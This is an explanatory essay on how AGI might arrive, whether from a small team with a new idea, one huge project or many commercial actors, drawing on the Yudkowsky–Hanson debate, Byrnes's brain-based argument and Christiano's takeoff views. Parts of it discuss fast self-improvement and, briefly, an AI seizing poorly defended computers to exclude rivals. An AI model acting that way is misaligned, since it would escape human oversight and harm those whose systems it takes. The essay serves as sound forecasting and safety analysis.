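# Pathways to AGI: one project or many actors, and how far each route can be predicted

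## What the routes to AGI are and what it means to predict them

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches capable humans across nearly all cognitive work. Over the past decade it has gone from speculation to a working target for many of the largest AI companies, and people who expect someone to reach it disagree about how that will happen. A small team might find a missing idea. One very large company or a government might gather enough computers, money and staff to build AGI alone. Or thousands of firms might each supply a part over years of ordinary business. A regulator deciding whom to watch, or a government estimating how much time it has, needs some view on which route is likely.

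Mark Gubrud used the term "AGI" in 1997, and Shane Legg, who did not know of Gubrud's work, coined it again in 2001 for a book by Ben Goertzel. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a Google DeepMind paper that tells this history, criticizes the current use of the term as shorthand for many kinds of highly capable AI.

### What counts as AGI

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Google DeepMind's *Taking a responsible path to AGI* (Dragan, Shah and colleagues, 2025) defines it as AI "at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks". These similar definitions can lead to different conclusions about whether AGI has arrived and who achieved it.

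Suppose a laboratory of fifty people builds a single system that reasons, remembers and learns as well as an educated adult, but has not yet sold it to anyone. Under Google DeepMind's definition, this is AGI, built by one project with a small staff. OpenAI's definition would also require the system to outperform people at accountancy, claims handling, drug development and most other paid work, with little supervision. The system may already have some of that ability, but much of the rest depends on records, tools and working habits inside other firms, so the final progress towards AGI would look like the work of many actors. A different route might produce ten thousand specialised products that together outperform people at most paid work, though none of them could handle an unfamiliar job. OpenAI's definition arguably covers that case because it refers to "systems" in the plural, whereas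 a test that requires one system to match one person does not.

*A Definition of AGI* (2025) tests AI against the abilities of one person. It covers abilities that well-educated individuals frequently have but excludes their combined knowledge, and it uses this distinction to separate "human-level" from "economy-level" AI. It also excludes motor skills. Read literally, OpenAI's definition includes plumbing and nursing, so a project trying to meet it would also need robotics.

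The companies' definitions also leave open which humans AI is being compared with. Fletcher and Khan (2026), in *Pathways to AGI*, point out that they could mean the best person at each task, a person picked at random or some average. Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to fix this in 2023 with a scale of skill levels, which *Defining AI Agents* (2026) summarises: a "competent" system reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "expert" one the 90th, an "exceptional" one the 99th, and a "superhuman" one outperforms everybody. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, use "AGI" for the competent level, roughly the median human on most cognitive tasks, which is a looser standard than matching capable people at nearly everything. They use "superintelligence" for AI that far exceeds the best humans, or large organisations of them, in nearly all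 cognitive work. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel objected that the scale grades skill finely but treats generality as a yes-or-no matter, and they proposed five levels of generality as well. If they are right, a forecast of "AGI by 2030" is vague unless the forecaster names a level on both scales.

AGI has also been defined by profit. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) cites press reports of an agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft under which OpenAI would have achieved AGI only once its systems could generate at least $100 billion in profits. That threshold suits only a company with a very large market. Safe Superintelligence, which Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024 after leaving OpenAI, is one of the neolabs (recently founded, investor-funded laboratories that put research ahead of products). It intends to build a safe superintelligence before it sells anything,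 so it could succeed completely without having earned any money. Fletcher and Khan add that a contractual threshold gives the firms reasons to postpone a declaration or to stay vague about what their systems can do. They also note pressure in the opposite direction, since Elon Musk has claimed in his litigation against OpenAI that GPT-4 and its immediate successors were already a form of AGI. OpenAI seems to use the term less than it did, judging by heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), a report on the company's new principles.

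### How companies make a present-day model

A model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which developers set through training rather than by hand. In pretraining, they run the model over a vast amount of human-made data, mostly text, have it predict what comes next, and adjust the parameters to reduce its errors. They then tune the model in several rounds, which include reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task such as a programming problem, a checker scores the attempt, and the training process adjusts the parameters to favour whatever scored well. Genewein and colleagues report that over the last year these later stages have begun to use as much computing as general pretraining, and even more.

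The company then freezes the parameters and deploys the model. Performance can still improve if the model reasons at length before answering, looks up documents or calls other software. Deployment also brings in revenue and records of customer use, and the company can use both to develop the next model.

Three inputs matter most: compute, data and algorithmic progress. Compute is the arithmetic that chips perform. *Training compute* is the total used to train one model, counted in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single operation on decimal numbers. Data is what the model learns from. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that high-quality human text may run out later this decade, and developers increasingly supplement this text with generated tasks and simulated environments. *Algorithmic progress* is improvement in methods that achieves the same result with less compute. For example, the compute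 needed to match the score of AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition model, has since fallen by a factor of about three each year, so after two years about a ninth of the original amount was enough.

Genewein and colleagues put rough rates on the growth of these inputs. Better chips give about 1.5 times as much compute per dollar each year, spending on hardware has grown about 2.5 times a year, and methods have improved about threefold. Multiplied together,

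1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25,

which they round down to a tenfold yearly rise in "effective compute", meaning the compute a developer would have needed with the old methods. The errors multiply as well. One newer estimate of algorithmic progress is sixfold a year, and with that figure the product doubles to 22.5.

Chip makers supply the factor of 1.5, investors and customers the 2.5, and researchers the 3. A project with a flat budget would still gain about 4.5 times a year from better chips and methods if it could learn of those methods, which has become harder. OpenAI had already said in its charter that it expected safety and security concerns to reduce its publishing. The other frontier companies, those that train models at or near the highest capability of the day, also have reasons to keep their methods secret.

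Genewein and colleagues describe a fairly broad consensus that current methods fall short of AGI, and they name some of what these methods lack: learning that continues after training, much longer working memory, and robust decisions in changing environments. They expect a large research community to add such capabilities step by step. People who imagine a small team reaching AGI first have in mind a different sort of advance, such as a wholly new architecture or way of training.

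### Two questions that separate the routes

A project is a team, company or state programme that tries to build AGI under a single leadership. A team of twenty may have a billion dollars, so calling a project "small" is unclear without saying whether it is small in staff, computing power or money.

Arguments about AGI often confuse the size of the project that finishes it with how much that project depends on the work of others. Even a very large project can depend heavily on others. For example, Nvidia supplies computing hardware to both OpenAI and Anthropic, and Fletcher and Khan report that the data company Scale AI served OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind at the same time. Employees also take know-how from one company to another. Several of the people behind the later training stages of OpenAI's GPT-4o left to found Thinking Machines Lab, and three of them returned to OpenAI in January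 2026.

In *Superintelligence 7*, a reading-group discussion of Nick Bostrom's book, KatjaGrace (2014) considered the period before "crossover", the point at which an AI system's own work becomes the main source of its improvement. Until then, most of the system's improvement comes from the rest of the world, which suggests that the rest of the world is improving about as fast. This inference holds for advances that everyone can use, but a small project could still improve faster by adding a secret advance to the shared ones.

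Taking the two questions separately gives four routes.

| Route | Who does the last step | What comes from others | Inputs that decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| A small project with a new idea | A small team, possibly a well-funded one | Chips, published research, often open-weight models | The idea, and enough compute to test it |
| One very large project | A single company or state programme | Chips, energy and earlier research, but little of the final work | Money, compute, staff and the will to concentrate them |
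| Many actors with ever better systems | Whichever company is ahead at the time, by a small margin | Nearly everything | Total investment, customers, suppliers, ideas that spread |
| Many systems, general only in combination | Perhaps nobody, or whoever connects them | Everything, including the other systems while they run | Variety of specialised systems, common standards, cost of joining them |

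(An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone may download and run.)

The combination route is the least familiar. Drexler (2019) argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* that very high general capability could come from a growing stock of AI services, including the service of developing new services, without any single all-purpose agent. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) calls a network of this sort "patchwork AGI" and gives the example of a financial report that no agent in the group could produce alone. One agent takes the job and hands the search for filings and market news to a second. A third extracts the figures, a fourth writes and runs code to find the trends, and the first assembles the result.

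Their case for this route is mainly economic. The best model costs too much for most tasks, so businesses buy cheaper, narrower ones and work on routing tasks among them. Even if general models become cheap, Tomašev and colleagues argue, specialised ones could still cost slightly less. That saving seems thin, since it must also cover the cost of finding, connecting and checking many separate systems. They concede that the network will stay sparse if those costs stay high. Another difficulty is that people may do what the software can't, and almost any collection of software becomes "general" with enough human help. Tomašev and colleagues would still count such a hybrid as AGI, in a weaker sense, if people did only narrow tasks while the machines set the objectives and coordinated the work. That condition is reasonable, but it would be hard to check from outside.

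The routes can also mix. A better program for distributing tasks could suddenly turn a loose network into a general system, and a very small firm might write that program. The firm's last step would be small, and it would depend almost entirely on other people's work. Counting this as a success for the small project would again confuse the size of the last step with how much it depended on others.

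### Date, route, winner and warning

Someone who claims to predict AGI may be predicting its date, route, winner or warning. The date is when AGI first exists, under a stated definition. The route is how it comes about. The winner is the project that gets there first, if there is one. The warning is how long before AGI arrives outsiders have good evidence that it is near.

A promise in OpenAI's charter shows how these routes differ in practice. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start assisting it. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". To keep this promise, OpenAI would have to identify the likely winner and put a probability on the date, both well before AGI is built. It could conceivably do this for a rival company with visible data centres.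 This would be much harder for a team that nobody has heard of, and if AGI came from the joint output of a thousand firms, there would be no project to assist.

How well a route can be forecast depends on whether there is past data on it. Genewein and colleagues, who study the later passage from AGI to superintelligence, find that forecasters can fit a statistical model to past figures only for the scaling of compute, data and models. Shifts to a new paradigm are far harder to anticipate, and scientists understand little about how large groups of agents behave. The same reasoning applies to the routes to AGI.

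The date of AGI is comparatively predictable on the many-actor route. Spending, compute and measures of ability such as the time horizon (the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model can complete) form long series, and a failure at one firm hardly changes the total. Even with these series, it is easier to predict how much compute there will be than what it will be able to do, and scaling laws try to bridge that gap. Which company will get there first is nearly unpredictable, because several are close together and a delay of a few months may change the order.

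With one very large project, the winner is generally easier to predict than the date. Few organisations could pay for it, so the list of possible winners is short. The date depends on when a board or a head of government decides to commit the money, which can't be extrapolated from a trend. There might still be decent warning, since construction on that scale is hard to hide. Some people also expect a runway, a stage at which the theory is firm enough for massive funding to bring AGI within a few years.

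If a small project builds AGI from a new idea, there is little evidence for predicting the date or the winner, and there may be almost no warning. In the combination route, observers could miss the arrival of AGI even though all the parts are in public view. Tomašev and colleagues think patchwork AGI may have no clear moment of arrival, and they suggest watching for networks of agents that routinely solve, across many fields, problems that no member can solve alone. It makes little sense to predict a winner for this route, and a predicted date is best given as a range of years.

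Small projects can bring the date of AGI forward but cannot delay it, as long as they do not slow the other routes down. Suppose, with invented figures, that trends give a 40% chance of AGI by the many-actor route within six years, and that small projects have a 1% chance each year of getting there on their own. If the two are independent, the chance that neither succeeds is 0.60 × 0.99⁶, or about 0.565, so the chance of AGI within six years rises from 40% to about 43.5%. Real routes share chips, staff and published research, so independence is assumed here only to simplify the calculation. In this example, small projects barely change the forecast of the date, but they account for many of the cases in which AGI arrives with no warning.

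## The case that a small project could build AGI

People who expect a small project to build AGI think the main thing missing is an idea. In their view, more chips and staff would help little without it, and a few people who found it could finish before anyone richer noticed. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, argued for a version of this view in 2008. Steven Byrnes makes a newer case in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), where he estimates how much computing, labour and time the last stage will need.

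### Yudkowsky, Hanson and Goertzel

In late 2008 Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated in a series of blog posts whether an AI could improve itself so quickly that the group that built it would leave everyone else behind. The posts later came out as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). "Foom" is a nickname for the AI's sudden rise.

Yudkowsky's argument starts by comparing an AI that rewrites its own methods of thinking to a bond whose owner reinvests the payments. If the owner spends the fixed annual payments, the total paid grows in a straight line, y = mt. If the owner reinvests them, the rate of growth is proportional to the current total, dy/dt = my, and this feedback makes the total grow exponentially. Yudkowsky expected the AI's self-improvement either to die out, because each improvement made the next one harder to find, or to run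 away, rather than follow a smooth exponential. He thought anything in between would require returns that diminish at exactly the right rate.

The equation also allows growth that neither stalls nor explodes. Suppose the rate of improvement grows a little more slowly than ability, as in dy/dt = my^0.9, starting from y = 1. The solution is y = (1 + 0.1mt)^10. At mt = 10, this curve has risen 1,024-fold and is still climbing, while the exponential has risen about 22,000-fold. The actual path depends on how hard AI research becomes as it advances, which can't be determined from the equation.

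Yudkowsky also thought insight mattered. In *Hard Takeoff* (2008), he expected a sharp jump when an AI understood AI theory as well as human researchers do, because it could then redesign itself deliberately. One reader objected that a working AI would probably be a small, already efficient program whose mind came from learning, which would leave less code worth rewriting. Today's models look more like that, with short programs and billions of learned parameters.

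In his exchanges with Hanson, Yudkowsky argued that a small project's AI would not need the rest of the economy, partly because its output would quickly become its own input. He also thought that differently designed systems would have less to share with each other, and that an AI that took over poorly defended computers could then keep rivals out of them.

Hanson answered with an imaginary company called UberTool, which uses a set of tools to improve those same tools and keeps the results to itself until it can undercut most industries. He said Douglas Engelbart came closest to trying this. In 1962 Engelbart saw that computer tools could help people build better computer tools, and in 1968 his team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. By the early 1970s he had lost most of his funding, and the team broke up. Hanson concluded that most tools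 need thousands of small insights from a large community of builders and users, in addition to the few big ones.

Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's loop was too weak. He compared a self-improving AI to the arrival of animal brains and human brains, and thought even farming was too small a comparison. That distinction seems fair, since a better text editor doesn't make the engineers who use it much cleverer. But the case for small projects still has a gap. The self-improvement loop only starts once somebody has an AI that is good at AI research, and a small team would have to get that far by ordinary human effort.

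Ben Goertzel proposed building AGI by designing the whole architecture directly. In his OpenCog project, several methods, including probabilistic logic and a search that evolves small programs, work on a shared store of knowledge. Goertzel expects each method to help when another gets stuck. For example, when logical deduction faces too many possibilities, patterns found by another method can narrow them down. If he is right, the main obstacle is finding a good design, which a small group can do. But nobody can tell from the design alone whether the methods will help each other at scale.

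### Byrnes's argument from the brain

Byrnes, a physicist by training who works on AI safety, argues that a design for AGI must exist because people have brains, though he doesn't propose one. The human cortex consists of about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers of cells. Byrnes thinks it uses a single, more or less uniform learning method that starts from random settings. The plan for the whole brain must also fit in the genome, which is rather small, and not much evolution separates humans from chimpanzees. Yet people used this one design to invent farming, science and rockets, which nothing on the savannah had prepared them for. Byrnes says the design has a "simple(ish) core of intelligence", which he thinks language models lack.

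This is also why Byrnes thinks AGI won't need thousands of firms to adapt it to their own work. Suppose a manufacturer wants AI for industrial design. Many economists expect people to do the development work, and many researchers who expect AGI soon think other AIs will do it. Byrnes thinks nobody will have to, because a copy of a future AGI could learn industrial design the way a person can. Eight billion people share roughly one brain design, and any of them can take up the field and learn it.

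The obvious objection is that somebody would already have found such a powerful method if it existed. Byrnes associates this objection with Paul Christiano, who took over the gradualist side of the argument from Hanson, as *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* recounts. Byrnes concedes that very profitable technologies rarely arrive long after they could have, but he offers exceptions, including wheels on suitcases and Bitcoin. He also points out that the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, remains unsolved despite years of a million-dollar prize. Wheeled suitcases don't help his argument much, because few people were looking for the idea. The Riemann Hypothesis is a better comparison because able people have tried hard to prove it, and a proof that takes a century to find may still be short. It shows that a simple answer can stay hidden, but gives no reason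 to think one exists in AI. The case for that rests on the brain.

Several people who commented on the essay interpreted the evidence from the brain differently. One cited the neuroscientist Beren Millidge, who thinks that machine learning researchers have already worked out much of how the cortex works. The commenter added that several newer architectures match the transformer, the standard design for language models, without clearly beating it. To him this suggested that they share a bottleneck and that most gains come from scale. Someone else replied that the bottleneck might lie in the whole approach, which is roughly what Byrnes believes. Another commenter, who had built models of the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, thought that the cortex and the transformer do roughly the same kind of thing. On that view, AGI might be a language model with some extra parts,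 and the companies that already have language models would be well placed to add them.

The genome argument is also weaker than it looks, because a small genome can still hold many separate tricks. One commenter suggested that the brain might depend on twenty innovations (an invented figure), each hard to discover. Because evolution works by small changes, each innovation would have had to be useful when it appeared, so a project that had found half of them should already have something that works. Another commenter disagreed, using the example of a steam engine. Engineers developed it through a series of cruder machines that all ran, but someone who copies a finished engine piece by piece may have nothing that runs until the last piece is in place. People who study the brain are also working from a finished design, so both commenters could be right.

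### Why he expects language models to fall short

Byrnes says he won't argue in the essay for his belief that language models will never reach superintelligence. Much of the rest is unconvincing to a reader who doesn't share that belief, because large companies might reach AGI with language models before a small team got its new method working.

He thinks the limit comes from imitation. Language models get most of their ability by imitating human text, which brings them quickly to what people already know but gives them no clear way beyond it. He points out that people can go further without anything to imitate. For example, deaf children in Nicaragua who had no sign language created one with its own grammar.

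Speaking in early 2026, Byrnes argued that millions of people in a sealed world would, over thousands of years, invent mathematics, science and an economy. He doubts that millions of language models could do the same with no new training data, because their parameters would stay fixed and they would have to hold everything they discovered in working memory. He also thinks that reinforcement learning on checkable tasks adds less than its cost suggests. He cited a finding that a model without this training usually produces the same answers somewhere in a thousand attempts. Picking one attempt in a thousand takes about ten bits of information (log₂ 1,000 ≈ 10), which is very little compared with what pretraining supplies. He acknowledged that research from outside the companies may miss what their best methods can do.

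One reply is that each generation of models could learn from the work of the last. A million copies might work for a week, and their developers could train the next model on the results. Byrnes expects errors to accumulate, because training a model on its own mistakes would entrench them and lead to more. That is plausible where nobody can check the results. It is less convincing where a computer can check a proof or a laboratory can run the experiment, and much of AI research can be checked in this way.

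His view had shifted a little by then. He no longer said that language models would "plateau", because a system can keep improving in some respects and never improve in others, as chess programs do. He also admitted that he would probably have underestimated what coding agents could do by 2026. He still expected superintelligence to come from a different method.

### One graphics card

Byrnes guesses that an AGI as capable and as fast as a person would need about one consumer graphics card, both to run and to train from scratch. He doesn't defend the figure in the essay and refers readers to his earlier writing on what the brain computes. He does argue that present trends can't refute it, because they may not hold for a new learning method. Different methods turn compute into performance at different rates, as researchers found in 2020 when they compared transformers with an older kind of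 network.

He also puts the claim relative to GPT-4, saying that the new method would need a thousand times less training compute than developers used for language models in 2022. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so a thousandth is 2 × 10²². An H100, a chip made for data centres, performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision common in training. Ten of them, which is the sort of equipment Byrnes thinks researchers would really use, would need

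2 × 10²² ÷ 10¹⁶ = 2 × 10⁶ seconds,

or about 23 days. This roughly fits his expectation that training to adult level would take a couple of weeks, so his figures are at least consistent with one another.

Another rough estimate, from the comments on *Foom & Doom 1*, is that a human brain does 3 × 10²³ FLOP of computing in a lifetime. That is fifteen times as much, and would take the same ten chips nearly a year. It would still cost only about $200,000 in 2025, and perhaps $30,000 five years later, which a small project could afford. Finding the method would be harder to fund, because the team would also have to pay for all the runs that fail.

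Another commenter thought arithmetic was the wrong thing to count, because brains have a vast number of connections and on many tasks a chip spends its time moving data instead of calculating. He said it would take about 5,000 modern chips to match the brain on this measure. He got that number from a chatbot and hadn't checked it, so it deserves little weight, but the general point could raise Byrnes's estimate a good deal.

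### From "seemingly irrelevant" to superintelligence

Byrnes thinks that perhaps 0 to 30 person-years of research would separate the new method's first impressive results from superintelligence. Fifteen people could do 30 person-years of work in two years, which is also his upper limit for how long this stage would take. At the lower limit, a single training run would go from the first impressive results to superintelligence within a week. In *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario built on language models, AI and its developers spend millions of person-years on the same stage.

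Byrnes gives several reasons for the low figure. The main one is that language models can already do a great deal, so a new method will attract little attention or money until it does something they can't. To do that, it has to learn language and do real intellectual work without copying people, and Byrnes can't think of an obstacle to superintelligence that wouldn't also block this earlier step. He compares this with AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself. Getting such a program to the level of a skilled human took a lot of work, and taking it far beyond took little more. Developers could also improve a brain-like system easily, for example by adding neurons, running it faster or making many copies that share what they learn. If they got stuck, they could consult about 100,000 existing papers on the details of the brain, which would make much more sense once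 somebody understood the outline.

His figure of 30 is small partly because he starts counting only once a method is impressive, which leaves out the years of obscure work before that. If "impressive" means doing what the best language models can't, the standard rises every year, and less work remains after a method meets it.

Byrnes doesn't need Yudkowsky's loop of self-improvement. He explains this with a formula from Nick Bostrom:

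rate of improvement in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance.

Optimisation power is the skilled effort put into improving a system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. People who expect language models to take off suddenly think recalcitrance is high and rising, but that optimisation power will rise faster once AIs do the research. Byrnes thinks recalcitrance will be low once someone finds the right idea, so a constant and quite small effort would be enough. He thinks the important progress would already have happened by the time an AI was good enough at AI research to speed things up.

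Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, disputed this step in the comments. He argued that somebody will have a worse version of the method before anyone has the complete one. It might be a thousand times less efficient than the brain, but a company with a large data centre could still run it and combine it with language models. He expects someone to train a system that automates big parts of AI research, using a much larger cluster, more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a graphics card. He also doubted that a method with a simple core would be quick to develop. He estimated that a 30-page guide could convey the core of modern language models, yet getting from that core to the present systems took years.

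Byrnes accepts that a worse version would come first, but he expects it to be unimpressive until the work is nearly finished. He doubts that parts of it would improve language models much, because developers already use the brain's other known tricks and lack only the cortex's. He also thinks that adding imitation would do harm. If Alice doesn't understand something Bob says, she asks what he means, and a module that made her repeat his words in similar situations would interfere with her learning. Greenblatt answers that people learn a great deal from one another, whatever one calls it, and that developers only need to find some use for the data.

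Byrnes and Greenblatt also disagree about the Go example. Byrnes likens current language models to the Go programs before AlphaGo, the DeepMind system that beat the best human players. Greenblatt points out that on this analogy, language models would first automate a large share of human work. A new method would then overtake the best people over a year or two using enormous computing resources, which sounds like the work of a frontier company rather than a small project. From the published training curves, he estimates that going from a skilled player to a strongly superhuman one took about 30 to 300 times more compute.

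In 2026, Byrnes added that the long series of efficiency gains in language models comes from their dependence on data and compute, so a brain-like method wouldn't have to repeat it. He may be right, but Greenblatt's argument rests on a much weaker assumption. If the new method works even poorly on a big cluster some months before it works well on a small one, large companies have a chance to notice it and catch up. Byrnes's argument requires the method to go from useless to nearly finished without an expensive, half-working stage.

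### Who could do it, and when

Because Byrnes guesses that training would take so little compute, he thinks tens of thousands of actors around the world would be able to train a superintelligence from scratch once the method is known and developed. This estimate is no stronger than his guess about compute.

Cheap training makes it possible for a small project to build AGI, but not likely that it will be first. Byrnes expects the crucial work to come from researchers who experiment with toy models and publish the results openly. A frontier company can read the same papers and has more people to try out the ideas. The small team wins if the field stays obscure until the end, as Byrnes expects. He compares the field to probabilistic programming, a branch of AI that has some enthusiasts and a few commercial uses but that most people ignore.

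He puts the date at "probably 5 to 25 years" away, which from June 2025 means 2030 to 2050, but adds that nobody knows. To support the early end, he notes that GPT-4 came only five years after the first large language models in 2018, and that those years included building huge data centres, which the new method wouldn't need. He doubts it will take less than five years, given where he thinks the research stands now. He presents the estimate as a personal judgement, supported by a few historical comparisons.

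One commenter saw no compelling reason to expect a much better method in the next 5 or 10 years. He argued that if language models fail, the main reason to expect AGI soon disappears, and that neuroscientists have long been looking for the brain's method. The reply was that computing on the scale of a human lifetime has only recently become cheap enough for researchers to experiment freely. This is a reasonable basis for expecting more attempts, but it is little evidence of whether one of them will work.

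### How likely a sudden success is

Greenblatt also gave about a 3% chance to the most extreme version, in which a small team with less computing power than 32 H100s builds a system that goes from unimpressive to superintelligent in under two weeks. This estimate applies only if no larger group has built powerful AI first and other groups aren't deliberately holding back. He called it his own rough view and said he would go slightly higher out of respect for people who disagree.

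That event is much narrower than the small-project route. It excludes a team with 500 chips that took a year, as well as Byrnes's own upper limit of two years. Greenblatt gave about a 10% chance of a broader event, a jump in capability worth at least two years of overall AI progress, happening before AI can fully automate AI research. Such a jump could come from a small team or a frontier company, so the chance of a small project reaching AGI by surprise is probably lower, at least in his view.

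Greenblatt thought that the money now going into AI should roughly halve the odds people give the sudden picture, because gradualists had predicted heavy investment before AGI and the other side hadn't. Someone at 50% would drop to 33%, but someone at 90% would drop only to about 82%, as their odds fall from 9:1 to 4.5:1. A person already convinced by the example of the brain can therefore accept Greenblatt's evidence and still think the sudden picture is likely.

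### What became of some small projects

Small groups have tried to build general intelligence for decades. Douglas Lenat started Cyc in 1984 on the theory that a machine needs common sense before it can learn much else, and his staff spent decades writing facts and rules into it by hand. Cyc found specialised commercial uses but never became a general learner. Other rule-based projects had the same problem. A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* who had worked with programmers from the 1980s AI boom recalled that they were extremely capable and made a heroic effort with rule-based systems, but that most of them came to believe they had taken the wrong path.

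OpenCog has a similar history but a more varied design. Goertzel and his colleagues released it as open-source software in 2008 and later began rebuilding it from scratch under the name Hyperon. The game programmer John Carmack founded Keen Technologies in 2022 with $20 million to work on agents that learn from experience. Keen has little money and few staff compared with any frontier company, and neither it nor OpenCog has produced AGI.

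Numenta is the closest of these to what Byrnes has in mind. Jeff Hawkins co-founded it in 2005 to work out how the cortex learns and to build machines on the same principles. The company published theories and working programs, and for a time applied its ideas to making ordinary neural networks run more efficiently. Twenty years without a general system is some evidence that the cortex is hard to copy, but only weak evidence against Byrnes. He describes existing simulations of the cortex as toys with no practical use and says the right theory hasn't been found. He also expects the right theory to look about as unimpressive until a year or two before superintelligence, so he would predict a dull record whether or not a project was on the right track.

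## The case for a long commercial process with many actors

Most technology develops through trade between firms, and on the many-actor route AGI does too. Thousands of companies make chips, models, software and services, buy from one another and keep improving what they sell, until some system or combination of systems amounts to AGI. People who expect this accept that somebody may have a brilliant idea, but they think no single idea will account for much of the result.

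### Why firms sell their tools

Robin Hanson invented UberTool, a company that hoards its self-improving tools, to ask what would make such a plan believable. In the posts by Hanson and Yudkowsky, he has the reader play a venture capitalist reviewing UberTool's business plan. The plan has some logic, because tools can form loops in which people use A to improve B, B to improve C, and C to improve A. When the loops are short and strong, the whole set of tools can improve very quickly. But Hanson thought such bursts usually run out, and he counted at most three in human history that had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

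Hanson also listed conditions that affect how far the best competitor gets ahead of the rest. The gap grows when earlier wins make later ones easier, or when quality depends on a few crucial choices. It shrinks when firms need each other's products, copy each other's methods or follow common standards. He thought the gaps had shrunk over time. One form of life seems to have wiped out every other on Earth, while farming and industry spread with much less difference between winners and losers, mainly because information leaked more easily.

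A firm that hoards its tools also forgoes the income from selling them. Suppose, for illustration, that a firm with 1,000 programmers develops a tool that saves 1% of their work. If it keeps the tool secret, it gains the labour of ten programmers. If it sells the tool to firms that employ a million programmers between them, the saving is worth the labour of 10,000, and the seller can charge for much of that. It can then use the income to buy tools it could not have developed itself. Hoarding is the better choice only if the secret advantage grows faster than the income would, as Yudkowsky expected with a self-improving AI.

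Hanson had made the general point in a 1999 essay, "Dreams of Autarky". He thought futurists tend to imagine space colonies, factories and AIs that supply nearly all their own needs, like the small tribes in which humans evolved. He wrote that small isolated groups become more capable over time, but small groups that trade do too, and they stay far ahead.

In 2010 Hanson added a comparison with New York. The land in and around the city was worth about $5.5 trillion in 2002, roughly a quarter of the value of all land in developed countries on the figures he cites. Anyone with a deep theory of cities could therefore make trillions by designing a better one, yet nobody worries that a team of theorists will suddenly build a city that outdoes all others. Cities work well because people get many details right, and he thought the same was true of minds.

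Byrnes would reply that a good learning method picks up the details of a mind, so people don't have to put them in by hand. Language models partly support this, since fairly short programs learned an enormous amount. But they learned it from text that millions of people wrote, so Hanson's point about dependence on others still applies in a different form.

Yudkowsky replied that trade keeps rivals level only while they need to trade. He argued that the owner of a modern computer sent back to 1950 couldn't use it to take over the world, because the computing industry depends on a chain of chip factories that wouldn't exist yet. A machine that could copy itself wouldn't depend on others in this way. AI companies are still far from that self-sufficiency in hardware, since they buy chips and electricity from others. They are closer in software, because an AI that improves its own training code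 needs no supplier for the improvement. Hanson's argument therefore better explains why a leading company would need chip makers than why it would share its methods.

### A slightly worse version first

Paul Christiano argues in *Takeoff speeds* (2018) that somebody should have a slightly worse AGI before anyone has a real one, because a slightly worse version of something is usually easier to build. This weaker system would already be enormously valuable, and could bring economic growth almost as fast and military power almost as great as real AGI. Many companies will therefore already be buying and improving AGI's predecessors by the time it arrives. This argument doesn't depend on trade, and Greenblatt's reply to Byrnes about a half-working method is a special case of it.

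The argument also applies to an AI that tries to improve itself, for example by looking for better chips to run on. Well before such an AI existed, chip companies would have been trying to improve the same chips with help from less general AIs, and would already have found many of the easier gains. The passage that Yudkowsky and Christiano debated in 2021 is about this earlier period, not what happens once a superintelligence exists.

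*Takeoff speeds* argues that change will be gradual, but only compared with a change that takes weeks. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano's test is whether world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year (2^(1/4) ≈ 1.19), against roughly 3% in recent decades, and would be by far the fastest growth in history. Christiano held the gradual view with only moderate confidence, giving about a one-in-three chance to a fast takeoff.

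People who expect a jump often point out that chimpanzees have brains built much like human brains but no science or industry, which suggests that a modest change in design can make a vast difference. Christiano answers that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for the ability to develop technology, and an ability can appear suddenly if nothing was selecting for it. AI companies do select for usefulness at every stage, with thousands of people working on it, so they should find most of the useful improvements as these become possible.

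This answer is weaker where a new method changes how fast the number of steps grows with the size of the problem. Suppose one program needs n² steps to handle n items and somebody discovers another that needs only n. With 10,000 items, the new program is 10,000 times faster, and nobody could have inferred that from small improvements to the old one. When a reader raised this possibility, others asked for an example with large economic effects, and the reader could offer only an unpublished result from a small research niche. Such large jumps may be rare in problems that many people already care about, because somebody has usually found the good method.

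Even if Christiano is right, his argument supports the idea of many buyers better than that of many builders. A single company could take the last small steps from a slightly worse AGI to a real one inside its own data centres, while customers paid for each version. For there to be many builders, the weaker versions must also be cheap enough for competitors to make, or profitable enough that investors will fund several attempts.

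### What a leading company needs from others

A company that pulls ahead still needs money, chips and customers. In scenarios such as *AI 2027*, the leading company has few economic limits, and its executives make most of the important decisions. A real company would have to keep raising money to pay for computing, which takes up its executives' time and gives investors a chance to ask questions. OpenAI's plan to build more of its own data centres makes it less dependent on Microsoft, but more dependent on SoftBank for capital, Oracle for servers and TSMC to make its chips. Partners can also influence who runs the company. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, Microsoft's support helped him return within days.

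Serving customers also limits an AI company, because it has to pay for computing whenever somebody asks a question, and a chip that is answering customers can't train the next model at the same time. By contrast, ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, grew from $1 billion to $100 billion in revenue in about six years with a service that earns money from advertising and costs little to offer to one more viewer. Netflix can likewise spread the cost of a series over any number of subscribers.

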